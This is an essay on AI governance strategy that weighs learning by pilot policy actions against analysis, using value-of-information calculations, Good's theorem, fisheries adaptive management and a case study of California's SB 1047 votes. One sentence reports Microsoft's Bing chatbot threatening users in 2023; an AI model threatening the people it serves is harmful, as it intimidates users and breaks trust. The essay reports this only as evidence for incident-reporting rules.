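# Which AI strategy questions can be answered by acting, and which need analysis

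## AI strategy questions and the two ways of answering them

AI strategy is the study of how people who want advanced artificial intelligence to go well should spend their money, time and influence. These people work in foundations, think tanks, government offices and AI companies, and most of them know roughly what they want but not which actions would achieve it. Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson, who write about existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects), use the term strategic uncertainty for not knowing which actions do good on average, which make no difference and which do harm. By extension, a question is a strategic uncertainty if its answer would change which AI policies, projects or campaigns are worth backing.

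A foundation with a few million dollars to spend this year might have three proposals to consider. One group wants to promote a state bill that would require large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Another wants to press the developers directly, through meetings, open letters and public criticism, until they make safety commitments and keep them. A third wants to do research. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026), a proposal for a new independent institute, gives examples of research the money could fund: checks on whether companies' safety frameworks (their written rules for testing and protecting powerful models) constrain them in practice, formal models of competition between developers, scenarios for regulators, and agreed facts about what happened in an incident. The foundation can split its money three ways, but how best to divide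 it depends on at least six things it does not know.

### Six uncertainties

Political receptivity is how willing lawmakers and officials are to adopt a given kind of AI rule. If the state's legislators would pass the bill roughly as written, the foundation can get a law by funding a campaign. If they would reject any bill that mentions catastrophe, the foundation would achieve more by spending the money on a narrower bill or in another state. Outsiders can misjudge receptivity. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, the former grantmaker recalls that in 2023 the world seemed to be starting to take AI risk seriously, but that fairly moderate attempts at regulation then met "incredible hostility".

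Developer responsiveness is how far AI companies change their conduct when people ask them to, criticize them or compel them. If a letter and some bad press are enough to change what they do, pressuring companies is cheaper and much quicker than passing a law. If companies sign commitments and then let them lapse, the foundation should lean towards the bill. Judging responsiveness means checking companies' conduct as well as their promises. The think tank GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* describes its researchers' work on frameworks for independent reviews of whether developers keep to their own safety rules.

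Public salience is how much weight people give an issue relative to other issues, regardless of which side they take. A large majority can favor AI regulation while almost nobody bases their vote on it. A legislator then loses little by opposing the bill, and the foundation probably does better to work quietly with committee staff. If many voters would punish a legislator for opposing the bill, a public campaign starts to look like the best use of the money.

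Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. How soon AI reaches human ability is a separate question, called timelines. In a ten-year takeoff, a state can pass a law, watch parts of it fail and amend it. In a takeoff of a few months, a legislature has hardly any time to respond, so people will have to rely on the rules, company agreements and understanding they already have. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues for studying such a period beforehand, so that decision-makers need less time to get up to speed. A foundation that expects a fast takeoff therefore has a reason to fund research now and to doubt any bill that takes effect years later.

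Moral weight is how much a unit of one being's welfare, or one kind of benefit, counts relative to another. *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), gives two cases where moral weight could outweigh every other consideration. If insects are sentient, there are so many of them that a policy's effect on them might matter more than its effect on people. The same might be true of processes running inside AI systems, if some of them have moral status. If the foundation came to think that AI systems' welfare counts for a good deal, it would want companies to make commitments about how they treat their models, a subject the state bill does not cover.

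The long-run sign of an action is whether its total effect over the long term is good or bad. In 2020 Luke Muehlhauser, who led AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* that the foundation's staff could not say whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk. Such regulation might increase the risk, for example by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. If so, the foundation should not support it at all.

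The answers interact. Receptive legislators are good news for the foundation only if the bill does good in the long run; if it does harm, their receptivity makes that harm more likely. Takeoff speed and moral weight both affect whether the bill does good in the long run. A delay in AI development is more valuable if people would otherwise have no time to prepare, and less valuable to anyone who gives great weight to the people whom earlier AI would help. How hard it is to make AI systems reliably do what their makers intend would also affect the foundation's choice.

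### Acting, analyzing and measuring

The foundation could try a pilot intervention, which is a real but limited action, such as a state bill or a request to a company, that people take partly to learn from the response. A bill's sponsors also want it to pass, so they may draft and time it for that purpose even where a different draft would teach them more. Alternatively, the foundation could start with analysis, which means reducing uncertainty by argument, modelling or the study of existing evidence, without intervening.

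Rozendal and colleagues fairly describe the advantages of both acting and analysis. It is hard to judge how receptive policymakers are without engaging them, and people who interact with a complex system often learn things that no outside observer could. But someone who approaches the wrong policymakers, or the right ones in the wrong way, can make governments less likely to take the subject seriously. They conclude that strategic uncertainty lowers the net value of learning by acting, because someone who does not know which actions do harm will also struggle to choose a harmless experiment. They say analysis carries less direct risk because its recommendations are general and several steps away from execution, which leaves room to catch mistakes. How much the risk of acting should worry the foundation depends on whether it can undo the harm. Sponsors can usually reintroduce a failed bill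 in the next session, but doing so does not repair the damage if the fight over the bill has turned AI safety into one party's cause.

Waiting has a downside, which is larger when no one learns anything in the meantime. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) examines proposals to delay the use of AI until people understand its harms. In his model, the case for delay depends on how regulators learn. When they learn from real-world use of AI, the model generally favors faster adoption, because use reveals the harms. The model covers adoption across an economy, not lobbying, but similar reasoning applies. If only a bill can reveal how legislators treat such bills, the foundation would learn little about this from another year of study.

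Muehlhauser's employer has itself moved toward answering strategy questions by acting. In 2020 its AI governance money went to research, to advocacy for the few goals its staff had come to trust, and to training and advice. By 2025, *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, by Berger and Oehlsen, described an iterative approach of "testing out different theories of change" (accounts of how an action leads to a desired result) and adapting to what the funder learns. The work they value includes both proposals to make large developers adopt safety practices, such as California's SB 53, and strategic analysis and frameworks for forecasting takeoff speed.

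Measurement, such as polling voters or testing how much an AI system speeds up a programmer, doesn't fit neatly into either acting or analysis. Like a pilot, it collects new data about a process, but like analysis, it doesn't try to change that process. Rozendal and colleagues treat inquiry into what the world is like as a separate class, "informing research", and point out that strategy research cannot do without it. A model of how different risk levels and timelines should change the allocation of money yields no plan until someone estimates the risk levels and timelines.

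Some work is hard to classify as either acting or analysis. An independent review of whether a company keeps its safety commitments is nominally measurement, but if the reviewers publish a finding of breach, they have also criticized the company, which is one of the foundation's three proposals. Surveys of experts are also hard to classify. In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* contacted 229 people the researchers thought knowledgeable and received 107 replies. It asked how respondents would feel about funding for each of 53 intermediate goals, which are more specific than "reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe" and less specific than a particular project. The survey produced new data about what strategists believed shortly before the release of ChatGPT, which can show where informed people agreed but not whether they were right.

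### What learning is worth

All three methods take money and time, so the foundation needs some way to compare them. One way is value of information, which is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if the decision-maker learns something before making it. Even without calculating this value, the foundation can tell that a poll is worth nothing to it if it would back the bill whatever the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises funders to pay for research that reduces "decision-relevant" uncertainty. Rozendal and colleagues point out that information also needs a strategic picture to be useful, because without one, someone who hears of a better method of gene writing has no idea what to do differently.

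Information also has to arrive in time. *Superintelligence 29*, a reading group's summary of the last chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, presents the argument that a discovery mostly makes an answer arrive earlier. An earlier answer changes little for many questions in mathematics and philosophy, but it can matter a great deal for questions about AI safety. Moral weight is hard to classify this way. It looks like a timeless philosophical question that better-equipped people could settle later, but a legislature may write rules about the status of AI systems long before philosophers agree.

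### Crucial considerations and uncertainty about sign

A crucial consideration is a fact or argument that would reverse a strategic conclusion, or at least force a major change of direction, rather than just improve an estimate. Bostrom explains it with a hiker who is fine-tuning a route by compass and then notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose. All of the hiker's reasoning about direction relied on the needle, so it is now worthless.

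Such considerations can come in sequences that point in opposite directions, which Bostrom calls deliberation ladders. His example is whether to fund nanotechnology. It could bring better medicine and cleaner energy, which is a reason to fund it, but it could also produce weapons of mass destruction, which is a reason not to. Irresponsible people will develop it if responsible people do not, which is a reason to fund it after all. But the responsible people are already ahead, and extra money would only leave everyone less time to prepare. The recommendation reverses six times before Bostrom stops, and he sees no reason to think he has reached the end.

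This leaves people with sign uncertainty, meaning they do not know whether they want more or less of something. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes, in a passage quoted by Rozendal and colleagues, "For many key parameters, we are radically uncertain even about their sign". He offers this as a reason to put strategic analysis first. He gives examples in a talk from the same year. He guesses that slower progress in computer hardware would be better, because faster hardware would bring AI sooner and let people build it with less understanding. He finds it very difficult to tell whether faster economic growth would be good or bad. He even wonders whether it is good for a secretary in Oxford's computer science department to save everyone some time by setting up a mailing list, since the main effect might be to speed up AI.

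For a funder, not knowing whether a grant will do good or harm is worse than not knowing whether it will succeed. Even a funder that is happy to back long shots can tolerate far fewer grants that do great harm than grants that achieve nothing. Open Philanthropy gives the example of a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of producing nothing. Its expected value (the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability) is 40 units. Suppose the grant has the same 40% chance of benefit, but a 40% chance of producing nothing and a 20% chance of causing 100 units of harm. It is still twice as likely to do great good as great harm, but its expected value falls to 20 units, which doubles the cost per expected unit of benefit from $25,000 to $50,000.

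### The simple sort

Bostrom also asks why crucial considerations come up so often when people try to improve the far future, but seldom when they want a healthy family and a decent career. One explanation he offers is that billions of people have pursued ordinary goals, tried many things and seen what happened, while nobody has had that kind of feedback on the next billion years.

The same idea underlies a common way of dividing the six uncertainties, called here the simple sort. On this view, people should learn about political receptivity, developer responsiveness and public salience by acting on a small scale, because legislators vote within a session, companies answer letters or ignore them, and campaigners can see whether the public turns up. Also on this view, people should rely on analysis for takeoff speed, moral weight and an action's total effect over centuries, because a pilot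 can't measure takeoff speed before takeoff, or the other two at all.

This way of sorting questions is a hypothesis, and evidence could count against it. A bill might fail for local reasons, such as one committee chair or a crowded calendar, so that its sponsors learn almost nothing about lawmakers in general. Old voting records might predict the next vote as well as a new bill would, with less effort. Takeoff may also be easier to observe than this sorting implies. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky says that progress since GPT-4 in 2023 has been gradual enough to give researchers two and a half years with models capable enough to be worth studying. Finally, the only two categories are acting and thinking, so it is unclear where a poll or a test of an AI system belongs.

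## How to calculate what a pilot or a study is worth

Decision theorists have a formula for calculating how much a particular pilot or study would improve a decision. To use it, a foundation needs a list of the actions open to it, the payoff of each action in each possible state of the world, and the probability of each state.

Write $a$ for an action, $\theta$ for the state of the world (for example, whether lawmakers are receptive or hostile) and $u(a,\theta)$ for the payoff. A foundation that learns nothing more should take the action with the highest expected payoff, $\max_a E_\theta[u(a,\theta)]$. If it could learn $\theta$ first, it would choose the best action for each state. The difference between the two is the expected value of perfect information:

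$$\text{EVPI} = E_\theta\big[\max_a u(a,\theta)\big] - \max_a E_\theta\big[u(a,\theta)\big]$$

Real pilots and studies give imperfect answers. If $x$ is the result of one, the foundation revises its probabilities after seeing $x$ and then chooses. The gain from doing so is the expected value of sample information:

$$\text{EVSI} = E_x\big[\max_a E_{\theta\mid x}[u(a,\theta)]\big] - \max_a E_\theta\big[u(a,\theta)\big]$$

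EVSI can never exceed EVPI, so EVPI is a quick first check on whether a study could be worth running. Health economists use it this way for medical trials. *Using value of information methods to determine the optimal sample size*, a study of alcohol treatment for people with HIV in East Africa, treats a positive EVPI as a necessary condition for a new trial.

### A campaign with and without a pilot

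Suppose a campaign for a state AI bill is worth +10 if lawmakers are receptive and −6 if they are hostile, because a defeat wastes money and may turn legislators against the subject. Not campaigning is worth 0, and the foundation thinks the two cases equally likely. Campaigning now is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2, which is better than staying out. If the foundation could first find out for certain whether lawmakers were receptive, it would campaign only when they were, for an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Perfect information therefore adds 3, so the foundation should not pay more than that for any research on receptivity.

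Now let the foundation try a pilot first, perhaps a narrow bill that asks developers for one annual report. Suppose such a pilot succeeds 80% of the time with receptive lawmakers and 30% of the time with hostile ones, since hostile legislators sometimes pass a harmless bill and receptive ones sometimes run out of time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, gives these results:

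| Pilot result | Chance of this result | Chance that lawmakers are receptive, given the result | Expected payoff of campaigning | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 55% | 73% | +5.6 | Campaign |
| Failure | 45% | 22% | −2.4 | Stay out |

The foundation would campaign after a success and stay out after a failure, so with the pilot it can expect 0.55 × 5.64 = 3.1. The pilot adds 1.1, a little over a third of what perfect information would add.

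The foundation has to weigh that value against the pilot's price and the time it takes. *Invasive urodynamic testing prior to surgical treatment for stress urinary incontinence*, a study of a diagnostic test, subtracts both the cost of further research and the losses from the delay it causes, and calls the remainder the expected net gain. In AI policy, the loss from delay can easily be larger than the pilot's price. If waiting for the pilot's result shrinks the stakes of the main campaign by a fifth, the 3.1 falls to about 2.5. If it shrinks them by more than about 35%, the foundation does better to campaign at once.

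The pilot's value also depends on what the foundation believed beforehand. With these payoffs, it should campaign whenever it puts the chance of receptive lawmakers above 37.5%. The pilot is worth most, about 1.9, to a foundation that starts at exactly 37.5%. A foundation that starts above 68% would campaign even after a failed pilot, and one that starts below 18% would stay out even after a successful one, so neither gains anything from running it. A weak pilot can also be worthless. If a pilot succeeds 60% of the time with receptive lawmakers and 50% with hostile ones, it provides some evidence, but the chance that lawmakers are receptive is still 44% after a failure, so the foundation would campaign anyway.

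In practice the foundation would have to guess the 80% and the 30%, but a rough guess is often enough to tell whether a pilot would be useful. I. J. Good's theorem, set out below, does not remove the need to guess.

### The same pilot and the long-run question

The payoff of +10 takes for granted that the law would do good in the long run. Suppose the foundation gives that a 50% chance. Suppose also that the pilot succeeds 55% of the time whether the law would do good or harm, because legislators vote without knowing what it will have done in fifty years. After a success, the chance that the law is good is

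$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.55}{0.5 \times 0.55 + 0.5 \times 0.55} = 0.5$$

which is where it started. A failure leaves it at 50% as well. The foundation makes the same choice whatever happens, so on this question the pilot's EVSI is zero. More pilots of the same kind would not help, because every result is equally likely under both hypotheses.

A pilot that tests whether lawmakers are receptive can also be worth nothing if the foundation doesn't know whether the law would do good or harm in the long run. Suppose a law passed by receptive lawmakers is worth +10 if it does good and −10 if it does harm, with equal odds, and the other numbers stay the same. Campaigning now is worth −3, so the foundation stays out. Learning that lawmakers are receptive doesn't change this, since the law they would pass is worth 0 on average. Learning only whether the law would do good or harm is worth 1, because half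 the time the law turns out to be good and campaigning is worth 2, as in the original problem. Learning both is worth 2.5.

*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* uses the term expected value of partial perfect information for the value of learning one unknown while the rest stay uncertain. Here it is 0 for receptivity and 1 for the long-run sign, but once the sign is known, learning receptivity is worth a further 1.5. A funder that starts with pilots because they are easier to run may be paying for answers it can't use yet. The calculation doesn't show whether any amount of analysis could determine the sign.

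### What learning by acting requires

The arithmetic implies some conditions for learning by acting. Someone must be able to observe the result in time to change the decision. The result must be more likely under one hypothesis than under another, by enough to alter the choice. The foundation must be able to bear the consequences if things go badly, and preferably to reverse them.

People who manage wildlife, forests and rivers have worked under similar conditions for decades. They call learning from their own decisions adaptive management. The US Interior Department's guide, Williams, Szaro and Shapiro (2009), *Adaptive Management*, lists nine questions for deciding whether the approach suits a problem, and suggests another approach if the answer to any of them is no. Several match the conditions above: there must be a real decision, uncertainty about what the options would do, monitoring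 that can inform the choice, and freedom to adjust afterwards. Managers must also be able to state their objectives and model what each hypothesis predicts. Written predictions would make it harder for a foundation to explain away its results. If it does not write down beforehand what receptive lawmakers would do with its narrow bill, it can attribute a defeat to hostility or bad luck, whichever suits it. *Adaptive Management* also warns that people expect the approach to be quick and cheap, when it is more likely to be slow and expensive.

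### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational person never expects to do worse by getting free information before choosing. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and traces earlier versions to an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

The proof turns on one inequality. Let $f(j,k)$ be the payoff of action $j$ in the cases where the evidence comes out as $k$, weighted by how probable those cases are. Then

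$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k f(j,k)$$

On the right, a person picks one action before seeing the result, while on the left they see the result first and pick the best action for it. Looking first cannot lower the expected payoff, because the person can still pick the same action every time. In the campaign example, campaigning adds 3.1 to the expected payoff from cases where the pilot succeeds and −1.1 from cases where it fails. A foundation that campaigns regardless expects the sum, 2. One that looks first expects 3.1, because it doesn't campaign when the pilot fails and gets 0 in those cases. The two sides are equal only if the same action is best whatever the result. The theorem is about expected payoffs, so a person who looks first can still be unlucky and act on a misleading result.

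For AI strategy, the assumptions of Good's theorem matter more than its proof. *Don't Look Now* (Ahmed and Salow) lists them. Gathering the information must be free in time and lost opportunities as well as in money, and it must not affect anything on which the success of the available actions depends. The person must also maximize expected utility and update beliefs by Bayes' rule. Political pilots routinely break the first two assumptions because they take a legislative session and can rouse opponents. The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that acquiring information can leave people worse off because of how others respond. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) includes this among the theorem's known exceptions, along with people whose beliefs are too imprecise to state as single probabilities. Many strategists would say that describes their own beliefs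 about the far future.

Ahmed and Salow argue that the theorem can fail even when looking is free and changes nothing. They imagine a clock with one hand, no markings and 60 possible positions, which an observer can read only to within one position either way. For 60 cents, the observer can buy a bet that pays a dollar if the hand is on an odd position, or one that pays a dollar if it is on an even position. If the hand is at 53, the observer sees only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so the observer buys the even bet and loses. The observer loses in the same way wherever the hand points, so it would be better not to look. The example depends on a disputed view of perception, in which people can have evidence without knowing exactly what that evidence is. It offers funders the modest lesson that a vague signal can be worse than none if they treat it as precise.

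Wheeler defends the older view that apparent exceptions involve a hidden downside to learning, and that the ordinary trade-off returns once a person counts it. For a funder, the two positions are usually almost equivalent. If a pilot would provoke organized opposition, the funder can treat that as a downside of the pilot or as a breach of Good's assumptions, but must subtract the harm from the pilot's value in both cases.

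Good's theorem also assumes that people already know what they value, so it doesn't cover questions of moral weight. London and Mohseni prove a counterpart for reflection on values. In their model, a person looks more closely at an option and finds distinctions within it that they had missed. For instance, two people fighting over a rare orange realize that one wants the seeds and the other the rind, so giving each the part they want is better than a vague "split". Pausing to reflect has positive expected value if the person doesn't already expect reflection to push the option's value in one direction, and thinks the newly distinguished options might differ in value. This supports some analysis of moral weight before acting, but it can't be used to decide how long to continue, because the proof leaves out any losses from delay.

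### Exploring and exploiting

A foundation that funds projects year after year has to choose between exploiting, which means taking the action that looks best on present evidence, and exploring, which means accepting a worse expected result now in order to learn more. *Adaptive Control of Fishing Systems* (Walters and Hilborn, 1975) points out that if managers only exploit, the fishery may settle into a suboptimal state that never produces the data to show that a better one exists.

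*Large-Scale Management Experiments and Learning by Doing* (Walters and Holling, 1990) distinguishes three ways of managing. In trial and error, managers start with haphazard choices and keep the ones that work. In passive adaptive management, they fit the single best model to past data, act as if it were true, and refit it as new data arrive. In active adaptive management, they consider several models and choose a policy that balances short-term results against the long-term value of learning which model is right.

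Walters and Holling's main example is the sockeye salmon of the Fraser River in Canada. Managers had kept the number of spawning fish fairly steady, but some analyses suggested that a much larger number would produce far bigger catches, with a gain of up to half a billion dollars. In a simplified version of the choice, keeping the current stock is worth 1 whether or not a larger stock would be better. Letting the stock grow as an experiment is worth 0.5 if the current level is best and 2 if a higher level is. At even odds the experiment is worth 1.25 on average, and it is the better choice unless managers are more than two-thirds sure that the current level is best. Monitoring at the current level could not settle the question, because both hypotheses fit what managers see there.

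The payoff of 2 is years away, so its value depends on how much managers care about future catches. Walters and Holling note that experiments are often pointless if managers discount the future heavily. A fast takeoff would have a similar effect on AI strategy. A foundation that expects laws and company agreements to matter for only two more years has little time to use what it learns from a pilot.

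Walters and Holling found that, for simple harvesting decisions, the best policy was either to ignore the uncertainty or to make a fairly dramatic change. Minor experiments "erode average performance without significantly improving learning rates". This is a problem for the simple sort, which recommends acting on a small scale. The weak pilot in the campaign example has the same defect, because it uses resources without changing the decision.

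Small experiments can mislead as well. Walters (1997), in *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems*, recalls that government biologists answered the Fraser proposal with a cheaper plan to raise numbers at one or a few spawning sites. Walters and Hilborn objected that salmon might recolonize abandoned streams only when the whole population grew. Pink salmon in the same river had shown a similar pattern, growing from a few thousand fish in one upriver tributary in the early 1950s to several million by the late 1980s. AI policy may have similar thresholds. Lawmakers' votes on a bill too minor for large developers to fight are weak evidence of how they would vote on one that the developers did fight.

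Experimenters can get more out of each trial if they have many similar units, such as lakes or, in the foundation's case, states. In another of Walters and Holling's examples, managers of ten units consider a new policy that is worth 0.5 per unit if it is a mistake and 1.2 if it is an improvement, against 1 for the old policy. If they ignore what they would learn, they should adopt it only when the chance of a mistake is below two-sevenths. If they count the learning, they should try it in all ten units when that chance is below about 45%, and in fewer units as it rises further. The case for experimenting is weaker if the units respond alike to outside events. American states have separate legislatures, but the same companies lobby in many of them and the same national disputes affect them all, so the foundation would learn less from ten state bills in one year than from ten independent trials.

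Timing can spoil the comparison in another way. In 1974 Canada began an experimental program to boost salmon numbers with hatcheries. The hatcheries did well at first, but then salmon survival collapsed at several of them, and the program's biologists blamed warm seas. When critics pointed out that wild salmon had not suffered in the same way, supporters replied that hatchery fish might be more sensitive to warm water. To test that, managers would have had to open hatcheries in different years. A campaigner whose bill fails in an election year also can't easily tell whether the timing was to blame, and could get a better idea by trying similar bills in different sessions.

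In adaptive management, such plans have often not been carried out. Walters took part in 25 planning exercises over twenty years. Seven led to large experiments, and he considered only two of those well designed. He describes obstacles including cost, fear of harming sensitive species, officials protecting their existing programs, and managers' belief that more detailed models could replace field experiments.

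### Acting early or late

The value of waiting for information depends on what people can still do once they have it. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, people can change its course cheaply but do not know what its social effects will be. By the time they know, the technology is so embedded in the economy and daily life that changing it is slow and expensive. Shen (2026) argues that AI worsens this dilemma because it develops quickly, is opaque and spreads across many sectors at once.

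The campaign example illustrates the dilemma. Suppose that waiting two years would reveal for certain whether lawmakers are receptive. Knowing this would raise the expected payoff from 2 to 5, but in the meantime companies and their customers would come to rely on practices that the law was meant to change. If a late law would achieve less than 40% of what an early one could, waiting is worth less than 2, and the foundation should campaign now despite the uncertainty.

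Collingridge's remedy was to spend less effort predicting a technology's effects and more effort preserving the ability to correct mistakes, by choosing options that people can reverse or adjust. When people can undo most of the damage from a mistake, there is much less reason to study the question first. In the example, perfect information is worth 3 because it avoids a loss of 6 half of the time. If the foundation could undo most of the damage from a failed campaign, so that it lost only 2, perfect information would be worth 1.

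### Rules that produce evidence

Some rules are worth passing mainly for the information they generate. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. They accept that poor understanding of the risks can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process rules, because those are how governments find out more. Their fifteen proposals include registering the most advanced models with the government, independent risk assessments, reports on incidents and computing power, and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the fifteen and the United States had fully adopted one, a government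 institute for AI safety.

Casper and colleagues base their case partly on the fact that AI companies control much of the existing evidence. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Casper and colleagues also note that lawyers commonly advise companies not to put known dangers in writing, since the documents can turn up in court. In the pilot calculation, a year without reported accidents is currently about as likely if companies kept quiet about accidents as if none happened, so it is weak evidence of safety. A legal duty to report, with penalties for hiding incidents, would make a year without reports stronger evidence.

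Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, whom Casper and colleagues criticize, do not reject all of this. They ask for a high standard of evidence when policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", and requiring developers to register a model is hardly a highly committal policy. The two groups disagree more sharply over whether process rules remain a light burden. Casper and colleagues reply that large developers have already promised to do the most burdensome things on the list, such as risk assessments. They also argue that reporting rules would lead to stricter ones, as some fear, only if the reports persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence is supposed to work.

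That answers the slippery-slope argument well, but not the objection that rules are hard to undo. CFG's *The closing window for AI governance* gives the example of the European Union's AI Act, which took more than three years to pass and will be difficult to amend. A reporting rule written for this year's models could stay in force long after its reports had stopped being useful. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration "practically negligible" next to the range of large-scale risks from AI, but the relevant comparison is with the part of those risks that the rule's information would help to remove.

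Legislators can partly address the objection by putting an expiry date in the law, so that a reporting duty lapses unless they renew it. But developers who expect a rule to lapse have less reason to build the systems that would make their reports informative.

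## California's SB 1047: a bill as a test of lawmakers

In 2024 California's legislature voted on Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which combined the two kinds of rule just described, limits on what developers may do and requirements that they produce evidence. The bill would have required the largest AI developers to write safety plans, hire auditors and report incidents, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Its author, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wanted to pass a law rather than run an experiment, but 120 legislators and a governor had to respond to a concrete proposal while some of the world's richest companies campaigned against it. The politicians' responses are evidence of how receptive they are to such rules.

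### What the bill required

The bill covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) places such models just beyond the flagships of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. A company that adapted someone else's covered model would have taken on duties of its own only if it spent more than $10 million doing so. Most startups would therefore have had no duties as developers, although much of the public argument was about startups.

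CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), which reproduces the legislature's summaries of the bill, lists its requirements. Before training a covered model, a developer needed a way to shut it down completely and a written safety and security protocol. The developer could not release the model, or use it for much beyond testing, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would "cause or materially enable a critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical or biological weapons and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. From 2026, an outside auditor would check the developer's compliance every year. The developer would report safety incidents to the state's attorney general, who could sue. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to assess whether a customer meant to train a covered model. The bill protected employees who reported violations,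 and it set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research.

Wiener and the committees changed the text several times, mostly to meet objections. The February version had no dollar threshold. Legislators added one later, and it assured smaller developers that the bill was not aimed at them. The biggest revision came in August:

- Developers would no longer certify compliance under penalty of perjury. They would send the attorney general an ordinary statement of compliance.
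- The bill would no longer create a Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would have charged fees and reviewed developers' annual certifications.
- The ban on release now applied if a model "will" cause or "materially" enable a critical harm. The earlier wording, "can" cause or enable, might have covered almost any capable model.
- The first outside audits moved forward from 2028 to 2026, which made the bill stricter.

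The August revision also reduced the information available to the public. It eliminated the Frontier Model Division, which would have published summaries of what developers reported. The final bill exempted the protocols and audit reports from California's public records law, though the attorney general could still read them in full.

### The votes

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Sources disagree on the tallies for the last two votes. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill, gives 49 to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate. The official count, which the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* repeats, is 48 to 16 and 30 to 9. The figures below for the earlier votes come from LegiScan's *Votes* (2024), which compiles legislative records.

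| Date (2024) | Who voted | For | Against | No vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 21 May | Full Senate | 32 | 1 | 7 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy Committee | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| 28 August | Full Assembly | 48 | 16 | 16 |
| 29 August | Full Senate, on the Assembly's changes | 30 | 9 | 1 |

Between May and August, votes for the bill in the Senate fell only from 32 to 30, while votes against it rose from one to nine. Most of the change may have come from senators who did not vote in May and voted no in August. The August amendments made the bill milder but did not win it more votes in the Senate, though they may have prevented larger losses.

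The final bill received yes votes from 78 of the 120 seats across both chambers, or 65%. Astral Codex Ten reports support from about 65% of Californians and "an even higher proportion of the state legislature", but the claim about the legislature is true only if the 17 seats with no recorded vote are left out. California requires a majority of all seats to pass a bill, so not voting has the same effect as voting no.

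Legislators knew that the bill was about catastrophe. Before the first Assembly committee vote, members received the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis that opens with a warning from current and former employees of AI companies. The warning's list of risks ends with loss of control of AI systems "potentially resulting in human extinction". The committee approved the bill 8 to 0.

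### Supporters and opponents

The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety, which works on catastrophic risk; Encode Justice, a youth group that campaigns on AI; and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit that contributed the idea of CalCompute, according to Astral Codex Ten. Elon Musk endorsed the bill, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, whose letter to Newsom was mainly about AI that copies performers' voices and takes their work. Lawmakers who voted yes may have had equally mixed motives, so the 78 votes are better evidence of willingness to regulate large developers than of concern about extinction.

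OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Musk's company xAI supported it. OpenAI wrote to Wiener that the federal government should set such rules, and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Anthropic had asked for changes, and after the August revision it wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain of this. With three of the largest AI companies against the bill, it is hard to believe some opponents' claim that it was a scheme by big AI companies to shut out competitors.

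Other opponents included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, who represents San Francisco. Fei-Fei Li, a well-known Stanford AI researcher, argued in a *Fortune* article that the shutdown requirement would cripple open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. Pelosi cited Li as an authority. The bill's supporters called the article false and pointed out that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Li's startup.

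Both sides cited polls. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, paid for a poll that found more opposition than support. Its question included claims that the bill would create a state agency to decide how AI models could be developed, that small startups could face fines of tens of millions of dollars, and that companies might leave California. Astral Codex Ten reports that people from both sides then agreed on a fair wording, and that a poll using it found Californians in favor by 62% to 25%, with strong support among both Democrats and Republicans. The jointly worded poll better indicates which side people would take after a short, balanced description. Neither poll measured whether the bill would change anyone's vote, so they provide almost no evidence of how much the issue mattered to voters.

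#### The case for the bill

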